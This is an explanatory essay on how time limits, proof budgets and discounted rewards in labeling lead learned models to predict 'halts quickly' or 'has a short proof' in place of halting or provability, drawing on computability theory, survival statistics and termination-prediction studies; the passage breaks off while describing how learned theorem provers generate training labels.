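# Learning "halts quickly" instead of "halts", and "has a short proof" instead of "is true"

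## Halting, provability, and what a bounded learner can have of them

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any computer program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. By the middle of the twentieth century, logicians had proved that no program solves it in every case. A machine-learning model can still learn to predict whether programs halt, or whether mathematical statements are provable or true, and many of its predictions may be right. But whoever labels its training examples can spend only a limited time running each program or searching for each proof. The model may therefore learn to predict whether a program halts quickly or a statement has a short proof, instead of whether the program ever halts or the statement is provable or true.

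A program that sets a counter to 0, repeatedly adds 1, and stops when the counter reaches 10^100 will halt, and someone reading the code can see this in a few seconds. If a labeler instead runs it for one million steps, sees that it hasn't stopped, and labels it "does not halt", the label is wrong. Faster hardware would not help. At a billion billion steps a second, the loop would take 10^82 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

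The trainer wants the model to learn halting, which is the *intended concept*. The label instead fits "halts within one million steps", which is a *surrogate*, meaning a resource-bounded concept that fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. The million steps are the *time limit*, t. A run that reaches t without halting is a *timeout*, and a program that halts only after t, like this one, is a *slow halter*. The *gap* is the set of cases on which the surrogate and the intended concept differ. A case in the gap has a *false label* if it is labeled wrongly, and a *missing label* if the labeler discards timeouts instead of marking them.

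### Halting, and halting by step t

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out one step at a time, without randomness and with as much memory as it needs. It halts if it reaches a stopping instruction after any finite number of steps. Assuming unlimited memory is useful even though real computers have finite memory. Every program on a real computer eventually stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats, but one gigabyte of memory allows more than 2^8,000,000,000 states, so the repetition could take too long for anyone to observe.

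H(t) is the set of programs that halt within t steps, and H is the set of programs that halt at all. H(t) grows with t, and H is the union of all these sets. A set is *decidable* if some procedure gives the correct yes or no answer for every candidate after finitely many steps. H is not decidable, but each H(t) is, because one can run a program for t steps and check whether it has halted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains the difference using a relation due to the logician Stephen Kleene. The relation holds between a program, an input and a record when the record describes a complete computation of that program on that input. Checking a record is a routine task that always ends. A program halts on an input if such a record exists, and the search for one ends only if one exists.

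*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the modern argument that H is undecidable. Suppose a procedure D correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input. We can then build a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses D to check whether p halts on its own text. If D returns yes, q enters an endless loop; if D returns no, q stops at once. When q runs on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when D returns that it does not. D is wrong about q, so no such D can exist.

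Textbooks usually credit this proof to Alan Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu accept that credit only with a qualification. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described machines meant to print the digits of a number forever. He proved that no machine can determine in general whether another machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The question about the symbol is equivalent to halting, since a method for deciding either would give a method for deciding the other. Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958.

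The argument is constructive, which matters when judging a trained model. If the model takes the place of D, the construction produces a specific program that the model gets wrong. If the model predicts that this program never halts, the program halts a few steps after the model's computation finishes.

The same construction limits how quickly the surrogate can be computed. If a procedure could decide "halts within t steps" for all programs in appreciably fewer than t steps, the program built from it would finish before step t and contradict the procedure's answer. A neural network that uses far less computation on an answer than the labeler used on the label therefore cannot reproduce even H(t) exactly. At best it approximates H(t), H, or something else from the program's text.

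For any computable rule that sets the time limit t from a program's length, some halting programs run for more than t steps. Otherwise, we could decide whether any program halts by running it for t steps and checking whether it had stopped, but halting is undecidable.

### What a run can confirm

If a program stops when we run it, we know that it halts, but if it is still running after a million steps, or 10^30, we don't know whether it will halt later. A set is *enumerable* if some procedure lists its members so that every member eventually appears. Stated precisely, the asymmetry is that the set of halting programs is enumerable, but the set of programs that never halt is not. To list the halting programs, we can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, adding each program to the list when it stops.

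The reason is a theorem that Emil Post published in 1944: a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement are enumerable (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on recursive functions includes a proof). If we could list both the programs that halt and the programs that never halt, we could decide whether any given program halts by watching both lists until it appeared on one of them, as it eventually would.

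Still, many individual programs that never halt are easy to recognize. A program whose only instruction is to repeat itself obviously never halts. Others return to an earlier state, which a monitor can detect. But a program can also run forever without repeating a state. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program will eventually print its last digit and keep searching through larger and larger numbers without ever repeating a state.

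Another example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since the eighteenth century, is true. Running the program would show that it halts if it reached a counterexample, but only a proof could show that it never halts.

### Short proof, proof, truth

A *theory* T is a fixed set of axioms and rules for writing proofs. Two examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. A proof in T is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules, and a machine can check it line by line. A statement is *provable in T* if it has a proof in T of any length, and *provable within length n*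 if it has one no longer than n. An arithmetical statement is *true* if the whole numbers are as it describes them, a definition that does not involve proofs.

A labeler who searches for proofs works with a *proof budget*, the length of proof or amount of search after which the labeler gives up. The natural surrogate is then "has a proof within the budget", and the intended concept may be provability in T or truth. If T proves only truths, the three concepts form a chain:

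has a short proof → is provable → is true

Neither arrow reverses, and the reasons differ.

A provable statement may have no short proof, even if "short" means within a generous limit computed from the statement's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* shows that provability is undecidable in every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, a small fragment of arithmetic. If every theorem of such a theory had a proof within some computable limit, one could decide provability by checking every text up to that limit. So for any computable limit, some theorems have only longer proofs.

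A true statement need not be provable, by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. J. Barkley Rosser's sharper 1936 version holds that any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. Either the statement or its negation is true, so some truth lacks a proof in that theory. Whether a statement is provable depends on the theory T, and the entry warns against reading the theorem as the discovery of truths that nobody can prove by any means. A truth that has no proof in T gets a one-line proof if it is added as an axiom, but this produces a different theory with unprovable truths of its own.

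Inferring "is true" from "is provable" also requires more than consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore gives a theory that is still consistent but proves a false statement, that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will halt. A trainer who treats "has a proof" as "is true" is assuming that the chosen theory proves no such falsehoods.

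If a program p halts, the statement "p halts" has a proof even in Robinson arithmetic, because a formal record of the run, checked step by step, proves it. For the loop to 10^100, that proof would have more than 10^100 lines. Peano arithmetic includes the principle of induction, which allows a short proof that the counter, going up by 1 each time, reaches every number, including 10^100. A program can thus run for a very long time and still have a short proof that it halts, so a surrogate about running time will err on cases that a surrogate about proofs gets right.

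Statements of the form "p never halts" are different, because no sound theory T has a proof of every true one. If it did, we could decide whether any program p halts by running p while going through the proofs in T one by one, until either p halted or we found a proof that it never does. But halting is undecidable. One program for which T lacks a proof is the program that searches for a contradiction in T. If T is consistent, the search never ends, but by the second incompleteness theorem T has no proof of that.

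Goodstein's theorem is an example from outside logic. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, exponents included. The first step replaces every 2 by 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 by 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general statement. It can, however, prove the statement for each individual starting number, because "this sequence reaches 0" then means that a certain program halts, and Peano arithmetic can prove every true statement of that kind.

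Truth in general is harder to decide than halting. A procedure can list all the halting programs, or everything provable in T, but no procedure can list all the truths of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetical truth cannot even be defined in the language of arithmetic.

### What success can mean

If a trained model always answers within some bounded amount of computation, the set of programs it labels "halts" is decidable and therefore cannot be H. The model must be wrong on infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a table of the exceptions would make it a perfect decider.

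It is tempting to conclude that such a model can have learned nothing better than "halts within t steps". That does not follow. "Halts within a million steps" is one decidable set. "Has a proof of halting in Peano arithmetic of at most fifty pages" is another, and the loop to 10^100 belongs to it. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, neither set contains a program that never halts, and a procedure that answers "halts" when a program belongs to either comes closer to H than one that uses only the time limit. Undecidability guarantees errors somewhere and leaves open where they fall. A sensible standard for a model has to be about the pattern of its errors, and three conditions can serve:

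1. At equal difficulty of reasoning, errors do not follow running time or proof length.
2. Answers approach the right one as the system gets more computation.
3. The system abstains when it has no grounds for an answer.

Each of these is easy to meet alone. Guessing by coin flip produces errors unrelated to running time, and a system that always replies "unknown" never answers without grounds. They are meaningful only when a system meets them together and also answers correctly at a decent rate.

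Testing the condition about running time requires comparing programs that differ in little else. The same argument shows that a loop to 100 and a loop to 10^100 both halt, so a model that gets only the short loop right shows signs of a time limit. A model could also get both right by answering "halts" to every counting loop. To detect this, the test needs a third program that starts at 0, adds 2 each time, and stops when the counter equals 10^100 + 1. This program never halts because the target is odd, which takes only slightly more thought to see.

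For proofs, one can compare a theorem with the same theorem joined to a thousand routine sums, which makes the proof much longer but the reasoning hardly harder. The comparison must hold difficulty equal because many programs run long because they are intricate, and a model that errs on those may have the right concept but too little skill. There is no agreed scale of difficulty. Changing one constant in an otherwise identical program avoids the need for one, but it tests only simple families of programs.

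The condition about computation can be misleading. It is easy to build a system that converges on the right answer about halting for every program. The system runs the program, answers "never halts" while it is running, and switches to "halts" if it stops, so its answer changes at most once and ends up correct. Yet after c steps, its answers match those of the surrogate "halts within c steps". A better system needs less computation relative to the program's running time. If a model is wrong at a glance about a loop that would outlast the universe, but right after a page of reasoning, its improvement does not come from raising a time limit.

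Even when a procedure's answers converge, no general method can detect when they have settled, because such a method would make halting decidable. Some questions are harder still, such as whether an arbitrary arithmetical statement is true or whether a program halts on every input. No procedure converges to the right answer in all cases of these questions, so the condition can hold only for part of the domain.

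The diagonal argument rules out a system that correctly decides whether every program halts, but it allows one that sometimes abstains. Such a system can run a program p while searching T in parallel for a proof that p never halts, and report whichever succeeds. If T is sound, the system is never wrong, but whatever T is chosen, there are programs for which it gives no answer. Each report rests on a *certificate*, which is a finite, mechanically checkable argument that a program halts or that it never halts. A finished run is a certificate, and so is the short induction for the loop to 10^100.

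A certificate is the best basis for an answer, though a practical standard may accept less. The scoring rules of the annual International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) imply one such standard. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if a checker accepts the accompanying witness, a description of an infinite path through the program, and 0 if the checker rejects it; a wrong "does not terminate" loses 16. "Unknown" scores 0. On average, then, "terminates" scores better than "unknown" only if the system is more than 16/17, or about 94 per cent, sure of it. The threshold is the same for "does not terminate" with a valid witness.

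Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used these rules to score 2025 language models on the competition's 2,328 C programs, about two thirds of which terminate. A program counts as terminating only if it halts on every input, not just one. For each program, they sampled ten answers from a model and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3,448, behind only PROTON, the winning verification tool.

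That is good evidence against the view that undecidability makes learned prediction hopeless, but weaker evidence about all three conditions. Each program in the set comes with an expected verdict, so these are cases that somebody could settle. Accuracy fell as the code grew longer, but code length does not measure running time, since a three-line loop can run longer than any program in the collection.

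Sultan and colleagues' results on abstention are mixed. The models seldom abstained on their own: GPT-5 answered "unknown" 0.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.3 per cent. Much of the weaker models' score came from the vote. Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, scored 225 points with single answers and 2,895 with the vote. Disagreement between samples is a useful sign that a model lacks grounds for its answer, but it fails when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, as one that had learned a time limit might well do.

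When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program would not terminate, the checker accepted its witness in only 41.4 per cent of cases. The rejected witnesses were properly formatted but wrong in content. In some of these cases, the model may have reasoned soundly but been unable to express its reasoning as a graph of program states. In others, it may have guessed correctly, and a score for verdicts alone does not distinguish these cases.

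### Stating the definition and labelling the cases

A language model can state the definition of halting in one sentence, but no procedure can correctly label every program as halting or not. These facts are consistent because defining a set doesn't always provide a way to decide what belongs to it. For example, mathematicians understand exactly what it would mean for a program searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture to run forever, but they don't know whether it does.

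The labeler with the million-step limit may similarly know what halting is, and writes "does not halt" beside a program that would halt later only because the procedure stops there. The labels then show which programs halt within a million steps, even if the labeler has the correct definition in mind.

A model's answer to "what does it mean for a program to halt?" is weak evidence of which concept it uses to judge programs, because it can give the textbook definition and then answer as if a time limit were part of it. A wrong verdict alone does not show that the model learned "halts quickly" either, since it may have the intended concept and fail to see why the program stops. If a wrong verdict on the loop to 10^100 comes from poor reasoning, the model should make a similar error on the loop to 100, and more time to think should help with both. If it comes from a learned time limit, the model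 should judge the loop to 100 correctly. Whether correct feedback could ever determine which of the two concepts a model learns is also disputed, and better definitions will not settle that question.

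## Labels made by running programs for a limited time

A training set for halting needs a yes or a no for each program, but a program that times out might still halt later. The labeler can mark it "does not halt", drop it, or keep it without a label, and each choice makes a model likely to learn a different concept.

### What each treatment teaches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labeler runs 1,000 programs, of which 600 halt within the time limit, 30 halt after it, and 370 never halt. The labeler sees 600 halts and 400 timeouts, and cannot tell which of the timed-out programs would eventually halt. The table compares how well three rules fit the resulting labels. The third rule, which always answers "halts", is a baseline for checking whether anything can be learned from the labels.

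| Treatment of the 400 timeouts | Labels | "Halts within t steps" | "Halts" | Always answer "halts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label them "does not halt" | 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 60% |
| Drop them | 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drop them, but add proofs that 200 never halt | 800 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Keep them without a label | 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Labeling every program that times out "does not halt" makes 30 of the 1,000 labels false. A model that correctly predicts whether each program halts therefore scores 970, while a model that correctly predicts whether each program halts within the time limit scores 1,000. The difference in accuracy always equals the share of programs in the training set that halt only after the limit.

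These 30 mistakes are all on programs that run for a long time, so they don't cancel out in training as scattered labeling mistakes often do. If the program text shows why a run is long, for example through a loop bound with many zeros, a model can match the labels better by learning that such bounds mean "does not halt". Collecting more data in the same way adds more examples of the same mistake.

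Dropping the timeouts replaces the false labels with missing ones. It also removes every program that never halts, so a model can score perfectly by always answering "halts". Certificates of non-halting can supply the negative examples. In the table's third row, a tool has proved that 200 of the 370 programs never halt. Always answering "halts" now gets a quarter of the labels wrong, but the surrogate still fits the labels as well as the intended concept does, because a program that never halts also does not halt within t steps. Proving that all 370 never halt would not break this tie. Only labels on programs that halt after more than t steps can break it, and the labeler cannot get those under the time limit.

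All these figures compare ideal versions of "halts" and "halts quickly". A real model computes neither exactly, and may end up with whichever rough approximation is easier to learn from program text. Training on false labels favors "halts quickly". If those labels are missing instead, the model's own biases determine which concept it learns.

### Timeouts as unlabeled examples

Leaving the 400 timeouts unlabeled seems the most honest choice, and statisticians have methods for such data. In *positive-unlabeled learning*, some positive examples are labeled and all other examples are unlabeled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may record only the positive results. A labeler who runs every program and records only the halts produces the same kind of data.

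The central quantity is the *propensity score*, e(x), the chance that a positive example with features x receives a label. For halting, it is the chance that the labeler confirms a program that does halt. The chance that a program with features x carries a label is then

P(labeled | x) = e(x) × P(halts | x).

The data reveal only the product. To recover P(halts | x), one has to assume something about e(x).

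The simplest assumption is that e(x) is the same for every positive example. The literature calls the labeled examples "selected completely at random" in this case. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that the labeled positives then look just like positives in general. This assumption fails under a time limit because the labeled positives are all programs that halt quickly.

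In the invented example, this assumption leads the learner to the surrogate again. Suppose 630 programs halt and each has the same chance, 600/630 or about 95 per cent, of receiving a label. The probability that exactly the 600 fast ones receive labels and the 30 slow ones don't is 0.952^600 × 0.048^30, or about 10^-52. If instead only the 600 fast programs count as positive and each is certain to receive a label, the observed pattern has probability 1. A learner that can tell fast programs from slow ones and looks for the best fit will choose the second explanation.

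Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call a constant propensity score e(x) unrealistic in many practical situations. The weaker assumption, "selected at random", lets e(x) vary as long as it depends only on features that the learner observes. A program's text and input determine its running time, so labels from a time limit meet this condition when the learner sees the whole text, with e(x) equal to 1 for programs that halt within the limit and 0 for those that halt later. If the learner sees only a summary, such as a count of loops, the running time depends on things outside the data and even the weaker assumption fails.

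Meeting the condition doesn't help much. Suppose the target is "the program halts", and halting programs are labeled only when they halt within t steps. Every program then gets the same label as it would if the target were "the program halts within t steps" and all such programs were labeled, so the data fit both explanations equally well. One common correction weights each labeled example by 1/e(x) to account for similar examples that the labeler missed. Programs that take more than t steps to halt have e(x) = 0, so no labeled example accounts for them.

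Breaking the tie requires a further assumption. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the chance of being positive and the propensity score both follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped functions of a weighted sum of the features, with different weights for each. They prove that the data then determine the weights. But the product of the two curves is the same in either order, so when this method is applied to halting, something beyond the data must settle which curve describes halting and which describes labeling. A time limit also produces an abrupt jump between 1 and 0, which a gradual curve in simple features of the text may fit badly.

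Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) estimate both functions together in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*. Their method matched or outperformed earlier ones on 20 data sets with various labeling schemes. This is encouraging when every kind of positive example has some chance of being labeled, but it offers little reassurance when one kind has no chance.

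### Timeouts as censored observations

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens, offers another way to keep the timeouts. A patient who is still free of relapse when a study ends is a *censored* observation: the relapse may come later, or never. Models for a population in which some members never have the event go by the name of *cure models*. The standard version, due to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952), appears in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) as

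S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t).

For programs, S(t) is the share still running after t steps, p is the share that never halts, and S₀(t) is the share still running after t steps among programs that eventually halt.

A cure model suits halting better than a constant propensity score does, because it treats a timeout after t steps as a running time greater than t. Cure models commonly require that the moment of censoring carry no information about the time of the event, a condition that *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) sets out. Medical studies can violate this condition when patients drop out because they are getting worse, but giving every program the same number of steps satisfies it.

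It is hard to separate p from S₀. In the invented example, 40 per cent of the programs are still running at the limit. The true values are p = 0.37 and about 4.8 per cent of the halting programs unfinished, but p = 0.40 with none unfinished and p = 0 with 40 per cent unfinished fit just as well. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) describes such cases as observationally indistinguishable, meaning that without enough follow-up, the data do not determine the share that never has the event.

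Maller and Zhou showed in 1992 that follow-up is sufficient if observation can continue at least as long as the longest possible time to the event. The share of subjects estimated to have the event by the last observed time then converges to the true share. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) notes that this longest time is unknown in practice, so analysts usually look for a long plateau at the end of the survival curve, where many subjects remain under observation and no more events occur. It proposes a formal test that uses a looser standard of "practically" sufficient follow-up.

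Biology may give some reason to think that a disease relapse is unlikely after thirty years without one, but we have no comparable general reason to think that a program that has run for a long time won't halt. No computable time limit based on program length covers all halting programs, so no such rule can guarantee sufficient follow-up. A plateau can also mislead. If a collection contains only loops to 1,000 and loops to 10^100, the curve drops early and then stays flat for as long as anyone could run the programs, even though every program halts.

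*Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) covers the case closest to this one, in which very late events are fairly common and observation may stop too soon. It corrects the usual estimate for events still to come by adding a term based on the statistics of extreme values. To see how such a correction can work, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 510 of the 1,000 programs have halted by 10,000 steps, 570 by 100,000 and 600 by 1,000,000. The gains are 60 and then 30. If each further tenfold increase in the limit brings half the previous gain, the remaining gains are 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on. They add up to 30, which is the true number of slow halters.

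The calculation depends on the halving continuing, and nothing in the first million steps can confirm that it will. Even a correct estimate doesn't identify which 30 of the 400 timeouts will halt. A trainer can use the estimate to check that a model doesn't label far too many or far too few timeouts "never halts". To teach the model about individual programs, the trainer needs features that predict halting in the same way among slow programs as among fast ones. Assuming that such features are available is close to assuming that the model will learn the intended concept.

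### A classifier trained on timeouts

Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, trained classifiers on labels made by running programs for a limited time. They wanted to help programmers find bugs that make software hang, but existing collections of programs with known termination behavior were too small for training. They therefore generated 950 C programs and 950 Python programs. They ran each program on many generated inputs (fuzzing) and labeled it non-terminating if it reached a preset timeout on at least one of them. They balanced the two classes and used 800 programs in each language for training and 150 for testing.

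This procedure wrongly labels a program "non-terminating" if it halts only after the timeout. It also wrongly labels a program "terminating" if it loops forever on a rare input that the fuzzer never tries. Alon and David did not state how long the timeout was or report any check for programs that halt after it.

An example in Alon and David's own paper shows how a timeout could produce a false label. A loop keeps subtracting 2 from a number d as long as d is smaller than another number c. With unlimited integers, the loop never ends once it starts. But they note that it does end with machine integers, because d eventually falls below the smallest number the machine can store and wraps around to a large positive one. With 64-bit integers and d starting near 0, that takes about 4.6 × 10^18 repetitions, or nearly 150 years at a billion a second, so any practical timeout would falsely label the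 loop as never ending.

The classifiers worked on the program's syntax tree, a graph of its nested instructions. One type, a graph convolutional network (GCN), weighs neighboring parts of the graph by a fixed formula, and the other, a graph attention network (GAT), learns the weights. Alon and David also tested the classifiers trained on C programs on two other sets of C programs, from SV-COMP and the Termination Competition. The labels in these sets did not come from the timeouts Alon and David used. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both average precision and ROC, and random guessing gives a ROC score of 0.5.

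| Test programs | Source of labels | GCN: average precision / ROC | GAT: average precision / ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 from SV-COMP (C) | Competition | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| 150 from the Termination Competition (C) | Competition | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| 150 generated (C) | Timeout | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| 150 generated (Python) | Timeout | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.92 |

The competition results matter most here because their labels don't share the timeout's errors. Both networks did well on them, so what they learned from timeouts carries over to actual termination. It's harder to tell whether they learned the surrogate, halting before the timeout. Average precision was somewhat lower on the competition programs than on the generated C programs, especially for the GCN, but the two groups also differ in authorship and style. Alon and David didn't measure how long the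 terminating competition programs run. If few of them run past the timeout, a classifier that had learned the surrogate perfectly would score almost as well as one that had learned termination perfectly, and both would beat the scores in the table.

The distinction may not matter much for their purpose, because a programmer whose software hangs for a week wants to know about it even if it would have finished eventually.

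### Timeouts in recent datasets and code training

More recent work on termination mostly gets its labels in other ways. Sultan and colleagues used the competition's expected verdicts. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (2026) uses 117 small C and C++ programs based on real bugs in open-source software. Of these, 56 fail to terminate and 61 have the bug fixed, so the labels come from the known bugs and their fixes. The HaltEval benchmark in *CWM* (2025) uses a 5-second timeout, but only to check a model's claim that a given input makes a program run forever.

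Timeouts are routine, however, when developers train or test models that *write* code. Developers usually run each program on test inputs and stop it after a few seconds. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) allows one second and treats a timeout as an error. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) allows five seconds per test and treats a timeout as a sign of an inefficient algorithm, so it would also classify an infinite loop as inefficient.

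The short time limit is often deliberate. Programming contests ask for solutions that are both correct and fast, so a timeout correctly marks a failure. The label becomes false only if someone later reuses it to mean "wrong" or "never halts".

Other developers try to keep slow programs from counting as failures. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the running time of a reference solution, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. This works because each problem has a known solution to measure against, but there is none for a program whose behavior is unknown. *Code-A1* (2026) comes closer to dropping unresolved cases. If a sample stays unresponsive after repeated attempts to run it, every answer in its comparison group gets a reward of zero. Training responds only to differences within a group, so the model learns nothing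 from that group. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates checking programs written by language models, reports timeouts separately from wrong decisions. On one task, a checker written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and timed out on the other six, for reasons the benchmark does not determine.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reran contest solutions that had exceeded their time limits, giving them 100 times as long. Between 16 and 40 per cent now passed every test, depending on how the model that wrote them had been trained and what tools it could use. Up to 11 per cent finished with a wrong answer, and 5 to 14 per cent ran out of memory, which they hadn't had time to do under the shorter limit. Between 42 and 68 per cent were still running. For the programs that hadn't finished normally, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether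 each was correct but slow or contained a bug.

If someone had labeled all the original timeouts "does not halt", at least 16 to 40 per cent of those labels would have been false. This range can't be applied to other collections of programs, because contest solutions written by a model are meant to finish, so programs that halt slowly should be far more common among their timeouts than among those of arbitrary programs.

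Zheng and colleagues also give some evidence that limited feedback during training affects what models learn to do. They trained copies of the same model with rewards that differed only in the size of the test inputs. In three repeated runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, 17.3 per cent of solutions to hard problems exceeded time or memory limits after training on inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, compared with 8.7 per cent after training on all inputs. The model trained on small inputs had learned to write programs that finish on small inputs. A model trained to judge programs rather than write them might behave differently, but its training signal would exert the same kind of pressure.

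If the limit is measured in seconds, the surrogate is also unstable, because whether a program finishes in time depends partly on the machine and what else it is running. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran the same programs in two execution environments. With a 10-second limit, the results were close. With a limit of a tenth of a second, one environment reported many more completions, because it measured much shorter times for the same code. Counting steps instead avoids this problem, and recording the limit beside each timeout lets later users know what the run established.

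### The same surrogate from discounted reward

A model can also learn "halts quickly" when every label is correct and no run is cut short. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and it usually learns to estimate the *value* of a state, the total reward it can expect from then on. Most methods *discount* later rewards by multiplying each one by a number g, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay.

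Let the states be those of a running program, and let halting be worth 1. Each earlier state is then worth g times the state that follows it:

V(state) = g × V(next state), with V(halted) = 1.

The value is g one step before the program halts and g × g two steps before, so a program that halts after n steps has the value g^n at its start. If a program never halts, applying the rule k times gives V(start) = g^k × V(state after k steps). This holds for every k, and g^k shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so if values stay within some fixed range, the starting value must be 0.

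In exact arithmetic, V is above 0 for every program that halts and 0 for every other program, so it is not a surrogate for halting. Anyone who could compute V exactly could decide halting. But the positive values can be extremely small. With g = 0.99, a program that halts after 1,000 steps has a value of about 0.00004. For the loop to 10^100, the value has more than 10^97 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the value to exactly 0 for any program that takes more than about 10,300 steps.

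A learned estimate goes wrong much sooner. If training penalizes the squared error, a model that predicts 0 for the 1,000-step program incurs a penalty of about 2 × 10^-9, far too small to matter next to its other errors. Anyone who turns the values into yes-or-no answers must also choose a cutoff, and any positive cutoff sets a time limit. With g = 0.99, "value above 0.5" means "halts within 68 steps", and "value above 0.01" means "halts within 458 steps".

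Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, give the same figure of 0.00004 for a reward 1,000 steps away and found that the effect matters in practice. They trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, including one in which the robot must reach 15 zones before any expires. The standard training method did worse without discounting, because total reward varies so much over a long run that it is hard to estimate. After they changed the method to predict that variation as well, training without discounting clearly beat training with g = 0.99 on the expiring-zones task.

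Moving g closer to 1 lengthens the horizon but doesn't remove it. A common rule of thumb is that the effective horizon is 1/(1 − g) steps, which is 100 steps for g = 0.99 and a million for g = 0.999999. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ten values of g from 0.5 to 1 on tasks with rewards at different distances. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were more spread out. A trainer who picks g by performance on the training programs may therefore choose a horizon suited to the programs that halt quickly.

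If g is exactly 1, the rule requires only that each state have the same value as the next. Along a run that never ends, any constant value satisfies this, including both 0 and 1, so the rule no longer distinguishes a program that halts from one that runs forever.

Researchers who train systems to meet goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually the door is open", face the same choice. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a logic that builds discounting into the meaning of its statements. Runs that reach an "eventually" goal sooner score higher, so "eventually halts" in effect means "preferably halts soon".

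*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) instead discounts by the number of visits to a goal state and ignores the time between visits. If a halted program counts as visiting the goal again at every later step, a program that halts after ten steps and one that halts after a billion have the same value, 1/(1 − g), and a program that never halts has the value 0. This removes the preference for speed, but the system is still rewarded only when it observes the goal. If the trainer stops every run at a million steps, the billion-step program gets no reward, just like one that never halts.

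## Labels made by searching for proofs

If a proof search runs out of budget, the statement remains unsettled, just as a timeout leaves open whether a program halts. But the labeler can also search for a proof of the statement's negation, and finding one gives a certified "no".

Researchers who build learned theorem provers produce labels of this kind on a large scale. Most of them aim to build a prover that finds proofs rather than a model that judges whether statements are provable. The part of the prover that comes closest to judging provability is a component that guides the search.

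### From a search to a training set

Learned provers work with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Metamath in which people write machine-checkable proofs. A *goal* is a statement the prover is trying to prove. A *tactic* is a proof step that replaces a goal with new goals that together imply it, or with none if it proves the goal directly. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

The prover learns to make two predictions. Its *policy* proposes tactics for a goal, and its *value function* scores goals so that the search can work on the promising ones. Training usually goes as follows:

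1. The search starts with one statement as its goal. The policy proposes several tactics, and the proof assistant applies them and rejects any that are invalid.
2. The search adds the new goals to a tree, picks the goal with the best score and repeats, until it has a proof or has used up its budget.
3. If it has a proof, the trainer pairs each goal in the proof with the tactic that worked there. These pairs train the policy.
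4. The trainer labels goals from the tree with what became of them, such as whether the search proved them and in how many steps. These labels train the value function.
5. The trainer updates the model and runs the search again.

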